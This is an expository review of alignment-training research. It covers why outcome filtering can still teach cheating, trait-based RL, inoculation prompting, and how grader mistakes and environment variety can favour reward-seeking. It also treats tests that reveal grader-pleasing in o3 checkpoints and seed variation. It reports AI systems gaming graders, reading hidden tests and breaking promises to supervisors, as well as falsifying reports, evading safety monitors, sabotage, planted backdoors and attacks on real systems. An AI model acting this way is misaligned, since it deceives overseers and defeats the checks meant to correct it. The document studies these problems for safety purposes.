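Training a model on good answers might still do harm if bad reasons are attached to them. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) demonstrated this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They instructed a model to cheat on programming tasks by writing code to satisfy a faulty test, and collected its answers. They then discarded every answer that cheated, deleted the instruction, and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions. After this training, the model cheated more often than before, even on new tasks of the same kind.

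The reasoning before each solution explains this. The model wrote that reasoning under an instruction to cheat, and discussed cheating more than usual even when the final code was honest. Fine-tuning makes the reasoning more probable as well as the code. In terms of the formula, the final code was equally probable under either tendency, but the reasoning was more probable for a model inclined to cheat.

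This procedure is nearly the same as the one Kutasov and colleagues used successfully. In both, researchers generated answers under an instruction, kept only those with the right outcome, and removed the instruction before training. Kutasov and colleagues' instruction encouraged ethical behaviour, while this one encouraged cheating, and each model moved towards the behaviour its instruction had encouraged. A developer who calculated the margin from outcomes alone would find nothing wrong with either dataset.

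Azarbal and colleagues set out to produce the effect, but something like it also occurs in ordinary fine-tuning. Engels and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, studied why filtering examples of unwanted behaviour out of fine-tuning data often fails to remove the behaviour. They traced two habits in a version of Gemini, blackmail in the fictional scenario and confusion about the date, largely to the *teacher*, the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both habits, while dropping the prompts did not, possibly because new answers add evidence for a different tendency and dropping prompts only removes some of the evidence for the old one. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the examples that remain after filtering pass on the behaviour, so developers can't yet screen for them.

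### Rewarding good traits in many domains

The largest published gains from varied training come from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote each conversation by combining one of 15 traits with one of 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, which would mean updating their software while most of them are working. Each conversation had its own grading criteria, and the researchers aimed for cases where neither general helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough.

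These conversations made up only 5% of the training, and the rest was standard material. A comparison model was trained on standard material alone, with the same amount of computation. On unseen conversations of the same type, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 and the comparison model 0.41. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations of deception, cheating, health advice and other matters. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

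Jagadeesh and colleagues then restricted the training domains to test how far the effects carried over. A model trained on trait conversations that excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations. Another model, trained only on health conversations, beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large gain, though the score was still low.

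To test what the extra conversations contributed, the researchers trained another control model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while trait training significantly improved seven. Difficult situations were therefore not enough by themselves. The reward also had to favour the intended behaviour in them, which is the role of q in the margin formula.

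The trait-trained model was also harder to steer toward bad behaviour. A prompt telling it to give poor medical guidance lowered its average score on five health evaluations from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.14. Both responded about equally well to a prompt asking for careful guidance. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's general alignment also held up much better than that of a model that had had no reinforcement learning, so this resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

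There is modest evidence that models have a single good character for training to select. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between scores on different alignment evaluations was only about 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, but far too low for one score to stand in for the others.

OpenAI didn't release its environments or data, so outsiders had to build their own. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the core experiments with open models and published their code, data and trained models. Their training runs were small, with 100 steps and 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, they reproduced the main findings, including gains in held-out domains and on alignment benchmarks, and greater resistance to harmful prompts. The results were much weaker on two other models, from the Nemotron and Inkling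 families.

Samyani and Jozdien suggest two reasons. Their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach those models anything, and newer models may have had less room to improve. The first would be another case of a margin that is enough for one model but too small for another. The second would be fairly harmless, since it means the models already behaved well on the tests.

### Changing what the examples imply

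When developers can't remove bad behaviour from the training data, or don't know how to reward a task without also rewarding some cheating, they can still try to limit what the model learns from it. This matters because a model that learns a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can also start to deceive people or give malicious advice in unrelated conversations, which is called *emergent misalignment*.

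*Inoculation prompting* adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, and developers leave the request out when they deploy the model. Suppose that, without being asked, a well-meaning tendency would produce cheating 2% of the time and a cheating tendency 80% of the time. Each example of cheating then multiplies the odds in favour of the cheating tendency by 40. If the prompt says that cheating is fine, the two probabilities might be 90% and 95%, and each example multiplies the odds by only 1.06. Ten examples multiply the odds by about 1.7 with the request and by about ten quadrillion without it. A model that cheats on request is following instructions, so the examples are much weaker evidence of a general habit of cheating.

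Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without that instruction. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. In another 2025 paper with the same main title, Wichers and colleagues found that a request tends to work better if it strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. The formula predicts this, because a request the model would ignore leaves the behaviour just as surprising as before.

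The method has also worked in realistic reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. Those that learned to cheat also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Telling them during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training each worked in the same study too.

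However, the inoculated models still cheated on more than 99% of the coding tasks. Inoculation stops a behaviour from spreading, but doesn't teach the model to do the task properly. The behaviour can also return when a later prompt resembles the training request, and a model that has practised obeying requests to misbehave may obey them more readily. Finally, developers can inoculate only against behaviour they already know about.

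Kutasov and colleagues did nearly the reverse. During training, they put an instruction to stop at nothing before highly ethical answers, and this lowered misbehaviour further. Behaviour, good or bad, is strong evidence of a model's tendencies when it goes against the prompt and weak evidence when the prompt asks for it.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* changes the network's internal activity instead of the prompt. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Researchers first look for directions in the network's internal activity that represent an unwanted concept, for example by reading the texts that activate each direction most strongly. During fine-tuning, they remove the chosen direction from the activity h at every step:

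$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The rest of the network never receives that part of the signal, so strengthening it can't reduce the loss, and training has to find another way to fit the examples. After training, the researchers stop removing it.

When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, blocking unwanted concepts reduced misaligned answers to general questions about tenfold, without harming performance on the coding task. The researchers also tested this on multiple-choice tasks in which an unwanted cue matched the correct answer throughout training, so the intended goal had no margin over the proxy. Blocking the cue can in principle still help there, because it makes the proxy less available to the model.

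This method's weak point is that researchers have to find the direction. If they miss it, or if the network represents the same concept in several ways, the network can still learn to use the proxy. If the direction also carries useful information, removing it may block part of the intended behaviour, as Fein and colleagues found when they tried to remove agreement from reward models.

### How far the gains carry

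Training a model on documents about AI behaviour before the final stages of training does not always have a lasting effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AIs.

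Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of documents survived reinforcement learning. Either of two differences might explain this apparent conflict. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, whereas reasoning training does little to reinforce a character the model learned earlier. Their documents also described a particular character in detail. No experiment has yet tested the two differences separately.

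Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

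The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, which used thousands of good actions in test-like cases, itself generalized poorly. They got their best results after comparing many variants of the data on the same blackmail-type tests. Their lowest figures therefore show what careful work can achieve on a known problem, and probably make the winning dataset look slightly better than it is. The audits are better evidence, but they also cover a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

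More recent work suggests that AI agents can speed up the search for good training methods. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on agents that proposed training methods for ten alignment failures, tried each on a model for about 30 minutes, and improved them over many rounds. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in open-ended audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these methods repair specific failures, which someone had to identify first.

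Most of this evidence is about average behaviour, but a reliable margin depends on how many seeds fail. The main results in *Teaching Claude Why* compare datasets without reporting the spread across seeds. Jagadeesh and colleagues' error bars show variation between sampled answers, not between training runs. Their whole gain is unlikely to be luck, because three models with different selections of trait conversations all improved and the helpfulness control did not, but this doesn't rule out occasional bad runs.

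*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports every seed of a toy experiment that trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times. The model chose its own reward after each answer, with no criteria. The request for the reward was worded one way in half the runs and another way in the rest. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models had very different characters. Some claimed human-like feelings, one type professed love for the universe, and another gave itself top marks for a "complete and well-structured draft". Nothing in the experiment favoured one character over another, so it is an extreme case of training without a margin. Nobody has published a comparable set of runs for training on advice, constitutional documents or beneficial traits.

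## When pleasing the grader predicts reward better than the intended goal

In reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning on written answers, a grader's decisions usually take effect without anyone checking them first. This gives an advantage to the proxy goal of seeking reward. A model with that goal does whatever it expects the grader to reward, so it can gain reward from the grader's mistakes, while a model that pursues the intended goal loses reward because of them.

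### How a grader's mistakes make the margin negative

Real graders sometimes reward behaviour that the developers don't want. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to solve logic puzzles by finding a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The grader checked only whether an answer gave the right result for each train, so the models learned to list the trains one by one and stopped looking for rules.

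Suppose a grader makes mistakes of this kind in 2% of training cases. "Do what the grader rewards" earns the reward every time, so its predictivity is 1.00. The intended goal earns it in 98% of cases, so its margin is 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02. The earlier formula, α(2q − 1), gives the same result. The two goals disagree only where the grader is wrong, so α is 0.02 and q is 0.

More data of the same kind can't reverse reward-seeking's lead, which grows from about 200 cases in 10,000 to about 20,000 in a million. The intended goal may still be favored at first if it is easier to learn. The compression rule for classifiers, which weighs a goal's complexity against its errors, gives a rough idea of how long that could last. If reward-seeking takes 10,000 more bits to describe, and the grader's mistakes add 0.14 bits per case to the intended goal's total, reward-seeking becomes the better description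 after about 71,000 cases. Reducing the grader's error rate to 0.2% would postpone this to about 480,000 cases, but wouldn't prevent it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) similarly concludes that more training can make an agent better at evading an imperfect safety monitor, and therefore less safe.

### What the argument takes for granted

Pleasing the grader has a predictivity of 1.00 only if the model always knows what the grader will reward. If the model guesses wrong in 3% of cases, that predictivity falls to 0.97. The intended goal then has a margin of 0.01, because a grader that is wrong 2% of the time still gives it a predictivity of 0.98. Mistakes that nobody could predict, such as a faulty test server that rejects good code at random, don't favour either goal. The margin therefore depends on the grader's predictable mistakes and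 on how well the model understands the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that current models seem to misjudge their graders, but further training usually reduces such errors.

A model can also benefit from a grader's mistakes without thinking about the grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, which means taking unintended actions that earn high reward. A well-known game-playing agent that drove its boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a coding model that notices it could cheat on a test, but writes proper code because it expects the grader to catch the cheating, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

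Other alternatives to the intended goal might therefore fit the rewards as well as reward-seeking does, such as "do the task, but skip any test that looks difficult" or a long list of tricks for individual environments. The negative margin counts against the intended goal, but it doesn't determine which alternative will replace it.

### What could change the outcome

The most direct remedy is to correct the reward. Halving the grader's predictable mistakes halves the negative margin, but even a perfect grader only brings it to zero. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates a perfect grader behaves as intended throughout training, so training can't penalize its strategy. In CoinRun, moving the coin separates the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level, because the reward stays with the coin. Designers can't separate reward-seeking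 from the intended goal this way, because a reward-seeking model follows the reward wherever they put it.

Inoculation prompting narrows the gap between the intended and the rewarded behaviour by permitting the cheating in the training prompt. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects outside training.

For the intended goal to have a positive margin over reward-seeking, the model has to understand its task better than it understands its grader. Developers can try to limit what the model learns about its grader by hiding the tests and grading code, but capable models look for them. Højmark and colleagues studied *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3 model (copies saved partway through training). On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints looked for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts. Their paper also cites an evaluation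 by METR, which tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

Developers can also try to make reward-seeking rare before reinforcement learning begins, since training can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) showed that a trait associated with high reward can't spread if none of the available actions display it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same idea to a model's motives, arguing that exploration determines which motives are tested against the reward.

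Even a very low starting frequency may be too high. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used fine-tuning to plant a hidden habit of consulting a tool that an attacker controlled. The tool always gave correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the attack's success rate from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others. Zhang planted this habit deliberately, and it isn't the same as reward-seeking, but reinforcement learning can evidently make a rare habit common when that habit earns more reward.

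### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, proposes a mathematical model of when this happens. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. In each training environment, the average reward is

$$R = p\,r + (1-p)\,l.$$

Here p is the frequency of reward-seeking attempts, and the *reward-seeking skill*, r, is the average reward they earn. The *local skill*, l, is the average reward the other attempts earn. It is called local because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to others.

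The *skill gap* is r − l. If it is positive, training makes reward-seeking more common. Both skills also improve with practice, at rates that depend on their *learnability*. A model practises a skill only by using it, so a strategy it rarely uses improves slowly. *Transfer* is the extent to which training in one environment changes p, r and l in the others.

Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum, so the model can earn full reward with or without reward-seeking. This resembles training with a perfect grader, where neither goal remains a better predictor of reward than the other. The outcome then depends on which one improves and spreads faster.

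In a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It may start ahead of the local skill and spread before that skill catches up. For example, a coding model that considers what the tests are likely to check may pass more of them early on. Or reward-seeking may start without an advantage but improve fast enough to gain one.

### Why more environments can favour reward-seeking

Adding environments helps reward-seeking if the habit of thinking about reward carries over between them and the local skills do not. A simplified calculation illustrates this, using the same kind of update as the fork example. Training changes the log odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(r − l), where p is the probability of reward-seeking and r − l is the skill gap. While p is small, 1/p therefore falls at a rate proportional to the skill gap.

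Let G be the total amount by which 1/p would fall in one environment before the local skill closes the gap. With N similar environments and full transfer of the habit, each environment contributes the same amount, so reward-seeking takes over when roughly

$$N\,G > \frac{1}{p_0},$$

where p₀ is its starting frequency. If G is 20 and reward-seeking starts in one attempt in 1,000, it takes over with more than about 50 environments. If it starts in one attempt in 10,000, this takes about 500. When only a tenth of each update carries over, the numbers rise to about 490 and 5,000.

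This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight line for its model too. It defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Making reward-seeking rarer at the start raises the critical diversity, but a developer who keeps adding environments can still reach it.

Whether the takeover happens can also depend on a small difference in starting frequency. With 50 environments in the simplified calculation, a starting frequency of one in 900 rises to nearly 100%, while one in 1,100 stalls at about 1%. Two starting models that seem almost identical could therefore end up with different goals. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, which examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, also describes "rich-get-richer"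 dynamics.

Variety in the training environments favors reward-seeking only because reward-seeking transfers between environments better than local skills do. If local skills transferred equally well, they would close the gap N times as fast in the simplified calculation, and the number of environments would no longer matter.

*Physics of RL* also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ from each other. Each one is a point in an abstract space, transfer weakens with distance, and the starting frequencies, skills and learning rates vary at random. Reward-seeking again became more common as the number of environments grew, provided that it gave an average advantage in skill and transferred at least as well as the local skills. The lines for different kinds of space had similar slopes. But the post adjusted the scale of each space to make the simulations manageable, so the critical numbers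 of environments have little meaning, and a developer can't use the model to determine whether 100 environments are safe or 100,000 are too many.

### Assumptions and objections

The model relies on several assumptions that the post describes as strong and unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that one number represents the tendency to seek reward in each environment, and that the effects of transfer simply add together. It also assumes that when an AI improves at a task without thinking about reward, it gets no better at the same task when it does think about reward. In reality the improvement would probably carry over, since a coding AI needs to be able to program whatever its motive. According to the post, including this effect would make it easier for reward-seeking to win.

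Thinking about reward might also have disadvantages that the model leaves out. Thinking about the grader takes extra words, so penalties on long reasoning would count against it. The post doesn't account for this when it claims that reward-seeking always fits the training signal. One commenter wanted the model to include how hard skills are to acquire. If reward-seeking still requires the local skill in each environment, it may not be worth learning in addition to those skills. But if one general strategy can replace many local ones, it may be easier to learn and win from almost any starting frequency.

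The same commenter gave arithmetic as an example of a skill that works in many environments but is unrelated to reward-seeking. This points to a gap in the argument, since the model treats everything except reward-seeking as local even though "do what the user wants" could apply just as widely. OpenAI's trait training on health conversations showed that good behaviour can carry over too. If the intended goal transfers as well as reward-seeking does, adding environments won't necessarily favour either one.

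Another commenter thought that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. Others questioned whether reward-seeking is the right target. An AI with a different goal could behave well in training as part of a long-term plan, without caring about reward itself. One reader proposed rewarding answers that stay on task and don't try to game the environment, but called this a "band-aid". The grader would still have to recognize gaming, and a capable reward-seeker could learn to avoid whatever the grader detects.

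*Physics of RL* proposes testing the model on small language models. Researchers would first fine-tune them to make reward-seeking more or less common, then apply reinforcement learning in one or several environments. If the model is right, reward-seeking should be able to take over from a lower starting frequency when there are more environments.

### Variety with a fixed amount of computation

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has since developed a more general framework with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces this framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. They aim to identify which pressure is spreading an unwanted trait so that developers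 can address the cause.

The framework predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Keeping the computation fixed matters because a developer who adds environments usually has less training for each one. For example, a million attempts in a single environment give a model plenty of time to perfect its local skills. If the same million attempts are spread over 1,000 environments, each local skill gets only 1,000, while a strategy that transfers fully still benefits from all million.

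This prediction also applies to desirable strategies that work everywhere, such as reading instructions carefully. It is a reason to expect reward-seeking only if reward-seeking gets more reward or spreads more easily than the intended goal. Predictable grader errors could give reward-seeking that advantage, so the negative margin and the effect of variety can reinforce each other.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

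A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals reward-seeking. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. Models can also act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, so the researchers needed a test that didn't rely on what the model wrote.

For the test, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used list comprehensions more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers called the difference between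 the two rates the gap.

Each copy learned from roughly 9,000 documents, or 20 million tokens. The documents described what the grader and users preferred but not how AI models responded, so the model couldn't simply imitate those responses. The researchers didn't put the information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize that it was being tested.

Giving the two parties opposite preferences also mattered. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and used them.

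The researchers validated the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the favoured party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started with a preference for the grader. The result still shows that a gap can reflect more than the most recent training.

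They then tested four checkpoints from a single capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and European law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. The models' choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't just becoming more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

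A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One set of documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader favoured finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader favoured honesty | Difference |
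|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted task completion barely changed its behaviour. The opposite belief made it keep its promise most of the time. A developer who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the model was honest. There was a similar difference in a task where the model could falsify reports.

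Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better, or reasoned long enough to remember them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the change. Growing reward-seeking is the most plausible explanation, but all four checkpoints came from one run, so the experiment can't show how often other seeds would produce the same result.

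The method also detected models that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat for reward. For one coding style, a cheating version of the open model gpt-oss-120b favored the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the margin rose only from 2 to 15 points.

### An attempt that did not reproduce the effect

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The developers had published checkpoints from before and after this stage, so the experiment could test whether it made the model more likely to side with the grader. The effect did not appear.

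The two experiments differed in ways that could explain this. Højmark and colleagues tracked four checkpoints through the training of a frontier reasoning model, while vigji compared the start and end of RLVR in a model with a different training history. *OlmoRL / GRPO*, a summary of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, lists about 100,000 prompts in four domains. OpenAI may have trained o3 for longer or in more varied environments, and either could have encouraged reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* predicts such a difference if Olmo 3 was still below the critical diversity, but can't show that this was the reason.

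The fine-tuning method may also have mattered. Højmark and colleagues updated all of o3's weights to change its beliefs, while vigji trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the original model. Fine-tuning with adapters did reveal strong preferences for the grader in gpt-oss-120b, so the method can produce a positive result. It could still have been less effective at changing Olmo 3's beliefs, or at making the model use those beliefs while coding.

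RLVR did make Olmo models more likely to mention that a prompt might be a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that the rate of such remarks was almost zero during pre-training, rose with fine-tuning, fell sharply during direct preference optimization, and rose again during RLVR. About three extra weeks of RLVR roughly doubled the rate between two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. But a model that notices a test may not be trying to please its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can reason about oversight and then ignore the grader's preferences or act against them.

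Meinke, who worked on the o3 experiment, believes that current models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He cites an incident in which AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had presumably never rewarded that attack, so he attributes it to a general pursuit of reward. Results from the controlled tests are less uniform. Late o3 checkpoints showed a large effect, Kimi K2.5 showed a small initial gap, and the effect was not reproduced in Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning can apparently increase reward-seeking, but how much depends on the model and its training.

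### Removing narrow proxies without rewarding the most general one

Varied environments helped the maze agents because each narrow proxy failed in some of them. They should help against many coding tricks for the same reason. A trick that always works in ten of 100 environments and never in the others has a predictivity of 1.00 in each of those ten, but only 0.10 across all 100. The proxy "do what the grader rewards" still works in all 100. If the graders make predictable mistakes in 2% of cases in every environment, the intended goal's margin over the strongest proxy stays at −0.02, however many environments the developer adds.

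Replacing narrow tricks with reward-seeking may still improve a model's behaviour while it expects competent grading. But it could make the remaining failures harder to find, because the model would behave well in anything that looked like an evaluation. Further training against bad behaviour might only teach it more about what graders check. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists whether reward-seeking models are harder to align as an open question. The concern is greatest for models that please the grader so they can pursue some other goal later.

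Developers who apply the remedy for narrow proxies to language models therefore need additional safeguards. Before adding an environment, they can check its grader for predictable mistakes, since an exploitable environment may strengthen reward-seeking in all the others. They can also include varied situations that reward the intended goal directly, as in the trait conversations, so that reward-seeking isn't the only strategy that works everywhere. They can repeat the test of opposite beliefs on checkpoints during training. If the gap grows as they add environments, better scores may mean the model is learning to please graders, even if every narrow proxy on their list has disappeared.

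## Repeating training across seeds: ensembles, averaging and selection

Repeating the o3 experiment with many seeds would take a great deal of compute, but small agents need little enough that they can be trained many times. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 of them in a simplified version of the maze where Langosco and colleagues' agents had learned to find a yellow line. The new mazes were five squares wide, had no dead ends and contained objects in pure colours, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to about 40 minutes.

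### Identical training, different preferences

In the first experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their seed learned to reach a yellow line. Each agent then played 1,000 test mazes containing two other objects. When the objects were a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went for the gem, as in the original study. When they were a green line and a yellow gem, many of the same agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem. Both groups kept their skill, and a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

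It looks as if some agents had learned "find the line" and others "find the yellow thing", but most of the difference has a simpler explanation. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in two channels and an agent can find it using either one. On a black background, the test objects then look like this:

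| Channel the agent uses | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

An agent that uses the red channel can't see a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses the green channel can see both objects and may choose the line, which an observer could mistake for a preference for shape.

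To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

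Both channels predicted the reward perfectly, so neither had a margin over the other, and the agents' choices depended on chance and on details unrelated to the goal. For example, with the original textured backgrounds, far fewer agents chose the red line over the gem than chose the green line over it, probably because the textures filled the three channels unequally. The asymmetry disappeared when the backgrounds were black.

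The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and no other capable agent did. Another did worse than random moves when both lines had a single pure colour. The researchers had searched thousands of measurements for oddities, so they were likely to find some. But they measured each preference over 1,000 mazes, so measurement error can't explain a preference as strong as the first agent's.

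One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. At a rate of 1 in 512, a developer who trained 100 agents would have an 18% chance of producing at least one such case.

These results come from a very simple setting. Real images rarely contain pure colours, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their mazes may have been too uniform for the agents to learn anything more general than a colour channel. The experiment is better evidence that seeds can change an agent's preferences without reducing its skill than of how often this happens in larger systems.

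### Seed variation in language models

Far fewer people have repeated training for language models, because each run costs so much more. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token predictions on the same text differed between models that other researchers had pre-trained from several seeds. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters. The larger models' predictions became more alike late in training, but those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

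Agreement also varied across words. The models came to agree on common and grammatical words, but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Cases where the intended goal and a proxy goal conflict are often rare too, so the seed may matter most in the cases that determine the margin. However, two models can predict the same word without pursuing the same goal.

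Seeds also matter in fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek. After spending weeks comparing datasets and training recipes, they trained one version of a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed.

| Seed | Average score | Score on logic | Answers not in the requested form | Typical length of reasoning |
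|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132–152 words across the three runs |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | |

The average scores differed by up to 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured, so they abandoned five conclusions. They kept one finding about the recipe because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

This experiment measured accuracy and format, not goals, and three runs are too few to show how often a bad one occurs. Its most useful result may be that some behaviours varied much more across seeds than others. All three models reasoned in Greek, as their training examples did, and at similar length, but one ignored the requested answer format far more often than the other two. A developer who checked only the language of the reasoning would have thought that the seed made no difference.

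Smaller effects can be just as hard to measure reliably. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined how training a model to answer in a particular style affected its use of stereotypes. Across three seeds, stereotyped answers increased by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest, and only the largest was clearly different from zero.

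To compare two training methods reliably, a developer needs enough seeds to separate a real difference from this kind of variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of runs per method:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation across seeds, Δ is the true difference between the methods, and the two constants give a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With their estimate of σ, 4.4 points, they would need about 11 runs per method to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, and they didn't have the resources for either.

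### What a series of successes proves

A reliable margin requires a low failure rate across seeds, which is harder to establish than a difference in averages. If a share f of seeds fail, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

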